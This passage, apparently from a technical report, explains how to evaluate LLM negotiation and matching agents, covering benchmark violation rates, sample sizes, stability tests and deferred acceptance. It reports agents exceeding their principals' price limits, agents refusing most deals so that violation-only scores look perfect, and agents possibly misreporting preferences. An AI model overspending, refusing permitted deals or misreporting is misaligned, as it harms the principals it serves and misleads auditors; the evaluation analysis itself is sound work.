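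Buyers broke their budgets only when these were set below the retail price, where the agent often had to walk away. Some agents also kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until the conversation reached its limit of 30 rounds. Zhu and colleagues call this a deadlock and found it especially often with Qwen2.5-7B on low budgets. A deadlock breaks no price limit, but it would break a limit on time or computing costs.

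These models are now old. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 mostly newer ones with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. The other side is a program that follows fixed rules, and an LLM only puts the program's decisions into words. The evaluator therefore knows the other side's private limit and can tell whether a deal was possible. Each model negotiated 1,800 times, and in a third of these negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides.

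Zhang and colleagues count a critical violation if the agent names a price outside the allowed range, goes past its own reservation price (the worst price its principal would accept), or takes an action the rules don't permit. Seven of the 13 models had no critical violations, and Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate, at 2.06%.

GLM-5.1 committed critical violations in 1.33% of its negotiations, and the behavioural profiles show that it went past its own limit in cases where no deal was possible. It never closed a deal in those cases, so someone who audited only the signed deals, and not the log, would have missed that it was willing to accept a loss.

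### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent breaks its limit with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 3% and n = 100, this is about 4.8%, so the agent would get a clean record in roughly one 100-run test in 20. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean record over 100 runs therefore rules out violation rates above about 3%, but not lower rates. If Cara's agent made 200 purchases a year and overspent on 3% of them, it would overspend about six times a year.

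Roughly, n clean runs rule out rates above 3/n. This approximation is inaccurate for very small n, so the table gives exact values.

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out (95%, one-sided) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | Opus 5.5 and requests for a second payment |
| 80 | 3.7% | All payment tasks for one model in Chen and colleagues' benchmark |
| 100 | 3.0% | |
| 300 | 1.0% | |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | All negotiations for one model in TERMS-Bench |
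| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

The first row shows how easy it is to use the wrong number of runs. Opus 5.5 made no payment errors in 80 tasks, but it received only nine requests to pay twice, which are too few to rule out a substantial error rate on that trick. Likewise, adding a thousand negotiations with generous budgets to Zhu and colleagues' experiment would have lowered every model's violation rate without making any model safer.

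Independent test cases are also hard to create. A tester may learn little more from a hundred rewordings of the same headphone purchase than from one, because a model that handles the first correctly will probably handle the rest for the same reason. It is better to vary the products, sellers and budgets, and then repeat some cases exactly to see whether the result changes. Chen and colleagues scored only one run per model and task, so their results don't show how often a model that passed a task would fail it on a second try. Their employer, BlockRun, runs the gateway that connected the tests to the models, so it has a commercial interest in the field. An independent repeat would help with both problems.

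Comparing two agents takes even more runs. A tester needs about 2,300 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% violation rate from a 2% one. Chen and colleagues' three best models each passed 79 of 80 tasks, and the 95% interval for their success rate is 93% to 100%, so it makes little sense to rank them on that evidence.

This is another reason to put a block outside the model. If software reliably stops every payment above 500, nobody has to estimate how often the agent would have made one. Large samples are then needed only for violations the block can't detect.

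### The agent that refuses everything

An agent that turns down every deal would get a perfect score on any test that counted only violations, because it would never overspend, double-book or promise the same tablet twice. One model in TERMS-Bench comes close to turning down every deal. The last row in this table is hypothetical, and the fixed program moves 30% of the way towards its own limit with each offer.

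| Agent | Critical violations | Possible deals closed | Share of the available gain won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 99.3% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.06% | 98.2% | 60% |
| Fixed program | 0% | 99.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 52.2% | 19% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini violated limits as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and less often than Qwen3.6-Plus. But it failed to close almost half of the possible deals and did worse for its principal than a program with one rule. Most users would probably prefer Qwen3.6-Plus with its spending capped.

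An agent can also lower its violation rate by refusing deals if the rate counts negotiations that ended without one. Zhu and colleagues calculate the rate this way, dividing the number of broken budgets by the number of all negotiations. Suppose two agents each enter 100 negotiations. One closes 100 deals and breaks the budget in five, while the other closes ten and breaks it in two. The second has the lower rate, 2% against 5%, but a fifth of its deals were over budget. In their results, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest out-of-budget rate of all nine models as a buyer. That rate alone can't show whether it was careful about its budget or just bought less.

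The remedy is to score the tasks that an agent could complete within its limits separately from those it couldn't. For the first group, the tester reports the share that the agent completed without a violation. For the second, the tester reports how often the agent stopped, which is the right result. If 80 tasks out of 100 are possible, an agent that refuses everything scores 0 out of 80 on the first measure and 20 out of 20 on the second. Chen and colleagues get a similar effect by counting a payment task as passed only if the agent pays correctly and delivers the right answer, so giving up counts as a failure.

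An agent that often refuses deals can still accept bad ones. In an extension of TERMS-Bench, models acted as merchants who also had to cover delivery and overheads. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the negotiations, but about a third of the deals it closed lost money.

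## Checking an outcome for stability

Suppose North's agent hires Ben and Dev, South's agent hires Ana, and Cara gets no post. Nobody has broken a limit, but Cara wanted to work at North, and North ranks her above both of the people it hired. A ledger doesn't show this missed match because it records only the deals the agents made. The stability test from matching theory finds such cases by checking whether any applicant and clinic who aren't matched with each other would both gain if they were.

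### What makes an outcome stable

μ denotes the outcome. μ(a) is applicant a's clinic, or ∅ if a has no post, μ(h) is the set of applicants at clinic h, and qₕ is that clinic's capacity. "x ≻ₐ y" means that a prefers x to y. The definitions below are the standard ones, as in *Two-Sided Matching Theory* (Cho, 2016).

- An outcome is *feasible* if each applicant has at most one post and |μ(h)| ≤ qₕ for every clinic h.
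- Clinic h is *acceptable* to applicant a if h ≻ₐ ∅, and a is acceptable to h if a ≻ₕ ∅, where ∅ stands for an empty place.
- Applicant a and clinic h are a *blocking pair* if they are acceptable to each other but not matched, h ≻ₐ μ(a), and either |μ(h)| < qₕ or a ≻ₕ b for some b in μ(h). In words, the applicant would rather be at that clinic, and the clinic either has room or employs somebody it ranks lower.
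- An outcome is *stable* if it is feasible, every partner in it is acceptable, and it has no blocking pair.

The test only swaps one person for another, so a ranking of individuals is enough. North's choice between {Ana, Dev} and {Cara, Ben} is undetermined, but the test doesn't need it.

Cho shows that if the clinics' preferences are responsive, the test doesn't need to look for larger groups of applicants and clinics that could all gain by rearranging themselves. Any clinic that gained from such a rearrangement would have to take on at least one newcomer who filled an empty place or replaced somebody the clinic ranked lower. That newcomer and the clinic would already be a blocking pair.

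### The checking procedure

A program can run the whole test in four steps.

1. Count each applicant's posts and each clinic's applicants. If any count is over the limit, report the outcome as infeasible.
2. Check that both members of every match find each other acceptable.
3. For each clinic, note whether it has room and, if not, which of its applicants it ranks lowest.
4. For each applicant, go through every clinic they prefer to their current result. If the clinic finds the applicant acceptable and either has room or ranks its lowest applicant below this one, record a blocking pair.

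Step 4 needs at most one comparison for each entry on the applicants' lists. With n applicants and m clinics, that is at most n × m comparisons, and usually far fewer. For example, *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2010) describes the American market for psychology internships, which had about 3,010 single applicants and 1,094 programmes a year. That makes 3.3 million possible pairs, but applicants listed only seven or eight programmes each. A checker would therefore need about 24,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

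The hard part is getting the preferences. *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues, 2014) proves that with n participants on each side and one place each, any method of verifying stability needs, in the worst case, a number of yes/no questions proportional to n². The simple pair-by-pair check already achieves this, so no method can do much better.

Each applicant has a set of clinics they would leave their current post for, and each clinic has a set of applicants it would make room for. A blocking pair is an applicant and a clinic that are in each other's sets. If one person knows all the applicants' sets and another knows all the clinics' sets, they can't rule out a blocking pair without exchanging about as much information as the sets contain. This holds even for a method that uses random sampling and only has to distinguish stable outcomes from ones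 that are far from stable.

An auditor who has only the applicants' lists therefore can't do the test. Ana's case is much easier to check because she only needs an answer from South, though she would have to trust that answer.

Sampling can still give a rough idea of how many pairs block. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs block, we can rule out a rate above about 1%, by the rule from the previous section. But at a rate of 1%, a market with 1,000 participants on each side would still have 10,000 blocking pairs.

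### Two stable outcomes for the clinics

The usual way to find a stable outcome is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Participants on one side propose to those on the other in order of preference. Those on the other side provisionally hold their best offers and reject the rest, and anyone rejected proposes to the next name on their list. The matches become final when no proposals are left to make.

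If the applicants propose, Ana applies to South and the other three apply to North. North holds Cara and Ben and rejects Dev, who has no other clinic to try, so the procedure ends. If the clinics propose, North makes offers to Ana and Cara, and South makes one to Ben. Nobody has two offers, so the procedure ends after one round, with Ana and Ben at the opposite clinics from before.

| Participant | Applicants propose | Clinics propose |
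|---|---|---|
| Ana | South (1st choice) | North (2nd) |
| Ben | North (1st) | South (2nd) |
| Cara | North (1st) | North (1st) |
| Dev | No post | No post |
| North | Cara and Ben (2nd and 3rd) | Ana and Cara (1st and 2nd) |
| South | Ana (2nd) | Ben (1st) |

Both outcomes are stable. In the first, only Dev would like to move, and North ranks both of its hires above Dev. In the second, Ana would rather be at South, but South prefers Ben. Ben and Dev would rather be at North, but North prefers Ana and Cara.

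### Two faulty outcomes

Now suppose the agents put Ben, Cara and Dev at North and Ana at South. Every applicant gets their first choice, but North has three people for two posts. The outcome is infeasible and fails step 1.

A program that skipped step 1 would pass this outcome, because no applicant wants to move and so there is no blocking pair. (If North had a third post, the outcome would be stable.) *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores two properties separately when it tests LLMs on college admissions, a kind of test covered in the next section. Assignment stability ignores whether the proposed assignment exceeds a capacity, while matching stability takes capacities into account. A model that passes the first and fails the second may have handled the preferences correctly but miscounted the places.

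The other faulty outcome is the one at the start of this section, with Ben and Dev at North, Ana at South and Cara unplaced. It is feasible, and every match is acceptable to both sides. Ana, Ben and Dev have their first choices, so the program only has to check Cara's list. North is full, but it ranks Cara above Dev, its lowest-ranked hire, so Cara and North are a blocking pair. Cara and South aren't, because South prefers Ana to Cara.

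The report should name the pair and the person the clinic would drop. Here, replacing Dev with Cara gives the stable outcome that the applicants' proposals produced. Dev is better off in the faulty outcome than in either stable one, so a blocking pair, though a fault in the outcome as a whole, doesn't show that every agent involved served its principal badly.

Fixing an outcome with one blocking pair can also take more than one replacement. Gonczarowski and colleagues construct markets of any size in which an outcome has a single blocking pair but shares no match with the only stable outcome. Once the pair gets together, their former partners are free, which creates another blocking pair, and so on until every match has changed. Gonczarowski and colleagues call the number of matches that would have to change the "divorce distance", and a program can compute it in reasonable time.

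The count of blocking pairs matters more when contracts are final, because it measures how many missed opportunities people can no longer act on. When people can still move, the distance matters more because it indicates how much disruption to expect.

### Why deferred acceptance gives a stable outcome

Deferred acceptance has to end, because nobody proposes to the same partner twice. When the applicants propose in the clinic example, they make at most seven applications.

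To see why the result is stable, suppose an applicant called Eva prefers some clinic to where she ended up. Since she worked down her list in order, she must have applied there earlier and been rejected. The clinic either found her unacceptable or was full of people it preferred. From then on, it only replaced people with others it liked better, so everyone it holds at the end ranks above Eva, and she and the clinic don't form a blocking pair.

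This argument works only if the clinic never regrets a rejection, and responsive preferences ensure this. If a clinic wanted a nurse only alongside a doctor, it might reject a nurse in the first round and want her back when a doctor applied in the second. Cho gives an example with two firms and three workers in which the firms' preferences over teams are not responsive, and every possible outcome is blocked by some firm and workers.

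When applicants propose and all preferences are strict, the result is also the best stable outcome for every applicant, because no clinic ever rejects an applicant who could have had a post there in some stable outcome. Suppose the first such rejection is of Eva, by a clinic that employs her in a stable outcome S. The clinic is full of people it prefers to Eva, and at least one of them, Finn, must not be there in S to leave room for her. Finn has not yet been rejected by any clinic he could get in a stable outcome, so he must prefer this clinic to his result in S. But then he and the clinic would block S, which contradicts S being stable.

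### Why the same people stay unplaced

Dev had no post in either stable outcome. When preferences are strict and responsive, anyone unplaced in one stable outcome is unplaced in all of them.

The proof is a counting argument. We can treat each post as a separate clinic with one place without changing whether an outcome is stable. We write A for the best stable outcome for the applicants and S for any other stable outcome.

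Everyone who has a post in S also has one in A, because they like A at least as much and prefer their post in S to having none. So A fills at least as many posts as S.

Suppose Eva fills a post in A that is empty in S. Her results in A and S differ, and she likes her result in A at least as much, so she prefers the post she has in A. She and the empty post would then block S, which can't happen because S is stable. Every post filled in A is therefore also filled in S, so S fills at least as many posts as A.

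The two outcomes therefore fill the same number of posts, so they place the same people and fill the same posts.

A checker can therefore run deferred acceptance once to see who should be without a post. If Dev's agent gets no post for Dev in that run, no stable outcome would have given Dev a job. The theorem also makes it easy to confirm that the clinic example has only two stable outcomes. Ana, Ben and Cara must fill the three posts, and the only arrangement not yet considered puts Cara at South and the other two at North, which Cara and North would block.

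A related result, the rural hospitals theorem, covers employers with vacancies. If a clinic has an empty place in one stable outcome, it gets exactly the same people in every stable outcome, so its vacancy can't be due to the choice of one stable outcome over another.

### What to report when several outcomes are stable

A checker shouldn't compare an outcome with a single correct answer, because a market can have several stable matchings and the checker would reject all but one. Cho gives an example with four participants on each side and ten stable matchings, and the number of stable matchings can grow exponentially with the size of the market.

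It makes more sense to report whether the outcome is stable and, if it is, where it falls in the range of stable outcomes. This doesn't require listing every stable outcome, because running deferred acceptance once from each side gives each participant's best and worst stable partners. Ana's best is South and her worst is North, so if she ends up at North in a stable outcome, she should learn from the report that a stable outcome with South existed. Cara gets North in both runs, so she gets North in every stable outcome, and any outcome that puts her elsewhere is unstable.

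The report can't show which stable outcome the agents should have chosen, because the two sides' interests conflict. If every applicant likes one stable outcome at least as much as another, every clinic likes the other at least as much. In the clinic example, Ana and Ben do better when the applicants propose, and both clinics do better when the clinics propose.

Adding up the applicants' ranks gives each outcome a single score. Fauchard and colleagues note that the stable outcome with the lowest total is the best one for the applicants. The totals here, which count only applicants with a post, are 3 when the applicants propose and 5 when the clinics do. But the score can't replace the stability test, since the faulty outcome that leaves out Cara also scores 3.

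The choice hardly matters in some real markets. When Kojima and colleagues computed both extremes for the psychology market, leaving out couples, very few applicants or programmes had different results.

Stability rules out mutual gains between an applicant and a clinic, but even in the applicants' best stable outcome, some applicants may still gain by exchanging matches with each other. In another of Cho's examples, two participants on the proposing side would both gain by exchanging partners, but the exchange would create a blocking pair involving a third.

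These results all depend on the preference lists the checker uses. The checker should take the lists from the principals' specifications rather than the agents' submissions, because an agent may have misreported its principal's preferences (discussed in a later section).

### Ties

In the cases so far, a stable outcome has always existed, so an unstable result meant that the agents had missed one. When preferences are more complicated, a stable outcome may not exist.

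Suppose North likes Cara and Ben equally, and everything else stays the same. In the outcome with Ana and Cara at North and Ben at South, Ben would rather be at North, and North wouldn't mind having him instead of Cara. Whether this counts as a blocking pair depends on the kind of stability being checked. *Core and stability notions in many-to-one matching markets with indifferences* (Bonifacio, Juarez and colleagues, 2022) defines three kinds for employers with several places.

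| Kind of stability | An unmatched pair blocks if | Must such an outcome exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Both would gain | Yes |
| Strong | One would gain and the other would not lose | No |
| Super | Neither would lose | No |

The outcome with Ben at South is weakly but not strongly stable, because he would gain and North wouldn't lose. The other outcome, with Ana at South and Ben and Cara at North, passes all three tests.

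A weakly stable outcome always exists because a program can break ties in any way and then run deferred acceptance. How it breaks them can change who gets a post. If a clinic has one post and two equally good applicants, either could get it, so the theorem that the same people stay unplaced in every stable outcome no longer holds.

The same tiny market has no strongly stable outcome, because the applicant who misses out wants the post and the clinic wouldn't lose by swapping. *Optimal Capacity Modification for Stable Matchings with Ties* (Ranjan, Nasre and Nimbhorkar, 2024) studies how many places to add so that a strongly stable outcome exists. A second post would be enough here. More capacity doesn't always help, though. If two more applicants were tied behind the first two, adding a third post would bring the problem back.

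A program can quickly check whether a strongly stable outcome exists. If none does and only the clinics' lists have ties, it can also quickly find the smallest total number of extra posts that would create one. An auditor can't add posts, so weak stability is usually the fair standard for a pass, with any pairs that violate strong stability listed separately. Weak stability isn't enough under an equal-treatment policy. Ranjan and colleagues point to such policies in Chile and Hungary, where a college may not reject a student while it admits others with the same score.

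Super-stability is useful when North's preference between Cara and Ben is unknown. As *Super-stability in the Student-Project Allocation Problem with Ties* (2018) shows for a related problem, an outcome is super-stable exactly when it is stable under every way of breaking the ties. The outcome with both at North is stable either way, so it passes. The outcome with Ben at South is stable only if North prefers Cara, so the result should be "undetermined" until someone asks North.

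### Couples

Two people who want jobs near each other have preferences over pairs of jobs, and one such couple can leave a market with no stable outcome. Suppose two clinics, East and West, have one post each. Gita and Hugo are a couple who will accept only Gita at East and Hugo at West. Ivo is single and prefers East to West. East prefers Gita to Ivo, and West prefers Ivo to Hugo.

If the couple get both posts, Ivo has none, and he and West block the outcome. If Ivo is at East, the couple and both clinics block it, because East prefers Gita and West has an empty post. If Ivo is at West or has no post, and the couple have none either, he and East block it. No possibilities are left. (Kojima and colleagues give this example, based on earlier work by Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn.)

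Finding out whether a stable outcome exists can also be computationally hard. One always exists if, among the jobs each couple finds acceptable, an improvement in one partner's job is always an improvement for the couple. Most couples don't meet this condition, because they would take two jobs in Boston or two in Los Angeles but not one in each. In the psychology data, only one of 167 couples met it.

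In practice, however, Kojima and colleagues found a stable outcome in all nine years of data, from 1999 to 2007. They also proved that the probability that a stable outcome exists approaches 1 as a market grows, as long as couples remain rare enough and preference lists short enough. Couples made up about 1% of applicants in the psychology market. These results give little assurance about a market of three or four people.

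Testing a given outcome is still manageable. The program checks the single applicants as before. Then, for each pair of jobs that a couple prefers to their current pair, it checks whether the clinics would agree. The psychology market had about 19 couples a year, who listed an average of 81 pairs of jobs each, so this adds only about 1,500 checks.

The only complication arises when a couple want to work at the same place, because the employer then has to compare groups. Kojima and colleagues had only rankings of individuals, so they had to assume how employers compare groups. Under their rule, an employer prefers its first and fourth choices to its second and third, a comparison that North's list leaves undetermined.

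If the outcome is unstable, the checker should also search for a stable one. Finding one shows that the agents could have avoided the problem. If the search fails, the checker should list the blocking groups without claiming that a better outcome was available.

### Applicants who use different amounts of a budget

A clinic might have 40 hours of work a week to fill instead of two posts, and some applicants take up more hours than others. *Stability Notions for Hospital Residents with Sizes* (Balasundaram, Krishnashree and colleagues, 2025) mentions refugee families who need different amounts of local services and children who need different numbers of day-care slots. A clinic may then have to drop several people to make room for one. An applicant and a clinic block if the applicant prefers the clinic and the clinic can make enough room by dropping only people it ranks lower.

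The smallest examples already have no stable outcome. This one is from Balasundaram and colleagues, with hours in place of their units.

| Participant | Hours | Preference list, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Jana | Wants 20 | West, East |
| Karl | Wants 20 | East, West |
| Lena | Wants 40 | West |
| East | Has 20 | Jana, Karl |
| West | Has 40 | Karl, Lena, Jana |

Jana starts at West and Karl at East. West prefers Lena to Jana, so Lena replaces her. Jana then takes Karl's job at East, and Karl takes Lena's at West. Karl uses only half of West's hours, so Jana moves there too. That leaves East empty, so Karl moves back, and everyone is where they started. All other outcomes also have a blocking pair.

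Deciding whether a market like this has a stable outcome is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. But if all the clinics rank applicants of different sizes in the same order, for example by placing every full-time applicant above every part-time one, a stable outcome always exists and a program can find it quickly.

In the general case, a checker can test for what Balasundaram and colleagues call occupancy stability. Under this test, a blocking pair counts only if the clinic would end up using at least as many hours as before. Assigning Jana to East and Lena to West passes because, although West prefers Karl to Lena, hiring him would leave 20 hours unused. An occupancy-stable outcome always exists and is quick to find. The right test depends on whether the clinic cares more about filling its hours or hiring the people it ranks highest, so whoever writes the specification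 has to decide which matters more.

Checking single applicants may no longer be enough, because Karl and Jana together could replace Lena without leaving any hours unused. West ranks Karl above Lena but Jana below her. If only the best newcomer has to outrank the person leaving, Karl, Jana and West block the outcome, and no outcome in this market is stable. If every newcomer has to outrank everyone who leaves, the three don't block it.

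The second rule is harder to trigger, but it doesn't guarantee a stable outcome either. *Hospitals/Residents with Inseparable Couples* (Hu and Plaxton, 2026) presents a market with four applicants and three hospitals where every outcome has a group that blocks it. The paper also proves that finding an outcome that no group blocks is NP-hard, even if no applicant needs more than two places and no hospital has more than two. It cites earlier work showing that even checking a given outcome against all groups can be hard. A practical audit would test single applicants, perhaps add groups of two or three, and report which group sizes it tested.

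A stable outcome may also not exist when hospitals pay wages from a fixed budget. *Approximately Stable Matchings with Budget Constraints* (Kawase and Iwasaki, 2017) keeps every hospital within its budget and accepts an outcome if no hospital could improve its result by more than a certain factor. *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Budget Constraints* (2017) restores stability by letting hospitals exceed their budgets by a limited amount. If the budget is a hard limit, only the first approach is suitable, because a checker using the second would approve overspending.

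### Preferences that vary by chance

All the tests so far assume that people always choose the option they rank higher. *Modeling and Solving Stable Matching under Probabilistic Preferences with Large Language Models* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for markets where each person has at most one partner. In its model, a person leaves a current partner for a new one with a probability that depends on the difference between the scores they give the two.

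For a man m and a woman w who aren't matched, let pₘ(w) be the probability that m would switch to w, and let p_w(m) be the probability that w would switch to m. The number of expected blocking pairs is

EBP = Σ pₘ(w) × p_w(m),

where the sum runs over all unmatched pairs. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary count of blocking pairs. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the decisions are independent, which may not hold for two people who have just had a good evening together.

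Outcomes no longer divide clearly into stable and unstable. The model never assigns a switching probability of exactly zero, so in any market with unmatched pairs, even the best outcome has an EBP above zero. A checker therefore can't require an EBP of zero, but it can compare outcomes in the same market. Some outcome always has the lowest EBP because the number of outcomes is finite.

It should also report the largest terms in the sum. An outcome with one pair at 0.9 × 0.8 has an EBP of 0.72. One with 20 pairs at 0.2 × 0.2 each has an EBP of 0.8, so it looks worse, although no single pair in it is likely to break away.

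The probabilities have to come from somewhere. Kong and colleagues used data from speed-dating sessions that Columbia Business School held between 2002 and 2004. They asked five LLMs to make yes/no decisions in the daters' place and fitted a curve to each model's answers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ + β)),

where Δ is the new partner's score minus the current partner's, λ controls how much the difference matters, and β shifts the curve. The resulting probabilities describe how the LLMs would behave, which may differ from how the daters would. That could be an advantage in a market where LLM agents make the decisions, but it doesn't measure whether the users would be satisfied.

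Anyone who reuses the fitted numbers should check the sign of β. Kong and colleagues interpret negative values as reluctance to leave a partner, and the value for GPT-4-Turbo is −2.48. But in the formula as printed, that value gives a 92% chance of switching to an equally good partner. Reversing the sign gives about 8%, which fits their interpretation much better.

They also propose a version of deferred acceptance in which each person accepts a proposal with the model's switching probability, and they report that it has a lower EBP than the ordinary procedure. The same kind of switching model both makes the matches and scores them, which weakens this evidence. A fairer test would score the matches using probabilities taken from people's own repeated choices.

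## Testing a model on matching problems with known answers

An experimenter who invents a market knows all the preferences needed to check whether a matching is stable. The experimenter can give a model all the preference lists and capacities, ask for a stable matching, and compare the answer with an algorithm's. This doesn't test the model as an agent, because it solves the whole market instead of acting for one participant. But an agent that misreads a ranking or miscounts places will fail its principal even if it never disregards an instruction.

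### Building the test

The tester first generates preferences, most simply by drawing each ranking at random, with every order equally likely. The tester can also use a master list, which gives everyone on one side the same ranking of the other side, as when all colleges rank applicants by one exam. A market with a master list has exactly one stable matching, and a program can find it by going down the list and giving each person their favorite partner still free. Random preferences can allow many stable matchings.

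Then the tester sets the capacities. Markets with too few places are worth including because someone must be left unplaced, as Dev is, so a model that places everyone has made a mistake.

A program computes the answer by deferred acceptance. It also checks whether the model's matching is stable, since a market can have more than one stable matching. The checking program should also be tested. In their 2026 study of undetermined questions, Hosseini and colleagues compared their checkers with a slower program that tries every possible assignment. The results agreed on all 1,800 random markets, each with at most five participants per side.

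A market with only one stable matching makes a poor test case, because the tester can't tell whether a model searched for the stable matching that is best for the applicants or for any stable matching. Hosseini and colleagues therefore discarded markets in which one answer satisfied two of the properties they were testing.

Each of those properties should have its own score. Here is how five answers to the clinic example would score if the check for blocking pairs ignores capacities.

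| Answer | Feasible | No blocking pair | Stable | Best for applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Cara at North, Ana at South | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana and Cara at North, Ben at South | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben and Dev at North, Ana at South | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ben, Cara and Dev at North, Ana at South | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody gets a post | Yes | No | No | No |

Neither column means much without the other, because a program could get a perfect score in the first by giving nobody a post, and in the second by always giving applicants their first choice.

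A model can also return something the program can't read, such as computer code in place of a matching. The tester should count these answers as failures or at least report them, because they tend to come from the hardest cases. Fauchard and colleagues, for example, calculate their scores from readable answers only. That usually makes little difference, but with one prompt only 79% of Mistral 7B's answers were readable.

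### College admissions with up to 20 students

Fauchard and colleagues generated 369 college-admission markets with 5, 10, 15 or 20 students. They varied the length of the students' lists, the total number of places and the number of students per college. They then gave each market to six open-weight models with eight prompts. The prompts told the model to use deferred acceptance, so the test measured only whether a model could carry out a procedure it was given.

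The table shows the results for the 171 markets with 5 or 10 students, with a prompt that describes the model as an expert in matching algorithms. Of the five models, only QwQ 32B is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Feasible | No blocking pair | Stable | Best for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
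| Mistral 7B | 22% | 56% | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen 7B | 23% | 26% | 4% | 4% |
| QwQ 32B | 100% | 92% | 92% | 83% |

Someone who checked only capacities would have passed nearly two-thirds of Llama 70B's answers, although only one in 20 was stable.

Mistral shows the opposite pattern. It produced far more outcomes without a blocking pair than the other three ordinary models, but this seems to be largely because so many of those outcomes, about 90%, were infeasible. Its infeasible outcomes had no blocking pair about two-thirds of the time, compared with only about a quarter of the time for its feasible ones. When a model puts too many students into popular colleges, fewer students want to move, so blocking pairs disappear. Fauchard and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that Mistral had a better grasp of stability.

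QwQ's perfect score for feasibility also needs care, because it covers only the smaller markets. By the rule for clean runs, its 171 answers without a capacity error exclude a failure rate above about 1.7% at that size. Over all 369 markets, 87.5% of its readable answers were feasible and 63% were stable. All its capacity errors were in markets with 15 or 20 students, so it must have made them in nearly a quarter of those. The other reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, did better, with 99% feasible and 81% stable over all sizes.

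The prompt also changed the results. QwQ's share of stable answers ranged from 58% to 72%, and no prompt was best for every model. Worked examples and pseudocode helped the ordinary models most but were among the worst prompts for the reasoning models. A tester should try several prompts before deciding that a model can't do the task.

Even the good results took a long time to produce. In a sample of ten markets, QwQ worked for an average of six and a half minutes on each, although a short program can solve the same problem almost instantly.

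### Larger markets, and mistakes in somebody else's answer

*Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (Hosseini, Khanna and Singh, 2025) tests models on markets with up to 50 participants on each side, where each participant is matched with one partner. The test has 2,850 questions based on 300 markets, half with random preferences and half with a master list. Some questions ask the model to find a stable matching. Others ask it to say whether a given matching is stable, repair an unstable one, or answer questions about the preference lists.

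They tested seven models. The two without special training in reasoning failed to solve even markets with ten participants on each side. The reasoning models did well at that size but much worse on larger markets. With 50 participants on each side and random preferences, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a stable matching in 8% of cases, and the other six models never did. Markets with master lists were easier, but performance still dropped at the largest size.

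Telling the models exactly how deferred acceptance works didn't help much, because they already knew the procedure but made mistakes carrying it out. With random preferences, the procedure takes on average no more than about 30 proposals in a market with ten participants per side and about 225 in a market with 50 per side. If a model handled each proposal correctly 99% of the time, it would complete 30 proposals without a mistake about 74% of the time and 225 proposals about 10% of the time.

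A pass or fail score doesn't show how bad a wrong answer is, so Hosseini and colleagues add two measures. The instability rate is the share of participants who belong to at least one blocking pair. The optimality rate compares the model's matching with the stable matching that is best for the proposing side. It is the number of pairs the two matchings share, divided by the number of distinct pairs that appear in either. If two matchings of ten pairs share eight, the rate is 8/12, or 67%. On both measures, every model did much better than a random matching. The failed answers therefore still reflected the preferences, which might be good enough for a first draft but not for signing contracts.

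The models also made frequent mistakes when they only had to judge whether a matching was stable. The basic models were especially prone to reporting blocking pairs that didn't exist. Repairing an unstable matching was no easier for the models than producing a stable one from scratch, and some repairs made the matching worse. These errors matter when one model is used to check another's work.

Extra training helped only in small markets. Hosseini and colleagues trained an open reasoning model on correctly worked solutions, and it outperformed the strongest models in the study at 10 and 20 participants per side. It still struggled at 50 per side.

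In all these tests, the model can read every list. But in one task from *EconEvals* (Fish and colleagues, 2025), the model has to explore its environment to match workers to jobs. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it proposes a solution, receives blocking pairs as feedback, and tries again over several rounds.

Each blocking pair gives information about the hidden lists. If a model proposes Ben and Dev for North, leaves Cara without a post, and is then told that Cara and North block, Cara must prefer North to having no post, and North must rank her above at least one of Ben and Dev. The score then depends on how well the model uses this information and how many rounds it gets. This is closer to an agent's work in that users rarely provide complete lists, but an agent in a real market wouldn't be given a list of blocking pairs.

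### Questions the preferences leave open

A test of only solvable problems can't show whether a model detects when it lacks the information to answer. Hosseini and colleagues tested for this in 2026 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. They paired questions that could be answered from the stated preferences with similar questions that couldn't.

The clearest results concern groups, such as North's choice between {Ana, Dev} and {Cara, Ben}. Given a ranking of 50 items, the models almost always answered correctly when one group was better position by position. When neither group was, the models gave that answer in at most 20% of cases. In the other cases, they nearly always picked the group with the highest-ranked item. A model that did this for North would choose {Ana, Dev} because Ana is North's favourite, even if North's actual ratings made that pair worth 11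 and the other 17.

All four models followed the rule every time, preferring one highly ranked item to a group of lower-ranked ones even when the group had more than 20 members. They rarely said they were making an assumption. Even when Hosseini and colleagues gave credit for answers that stated the assumption, no model scored above 23%. When the questions asked which pair of dishes a person would prefer, instead of using abstract notation, GPT-5.2 still never said that the preferences didn't determine the answer, and gpt-oss said so only 2% of the time.

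The models had similar trouble with missing items. When two of the four items in a question weren't on the user's list, Claude, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss never ranked only the two that were. Gemini did so at most 20% of the time, and it sometimes completed a short list by adding the missing items in alphabetical order. If Cara had ranked three flats and asked about a fourth, a model that did this could confidently rank the fourth by its street name.

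Models made errors in both directions on some questions. Hosseini and colleagues gave the models 150 statements of the form "A over B" about 100 items, and asked which of two items was preferred. A chain of statements gave the answer in half of the cases, and no such chain existed in the rest. The researchers asked each question in open form, then as multiple choice with "not enough information" among the options.

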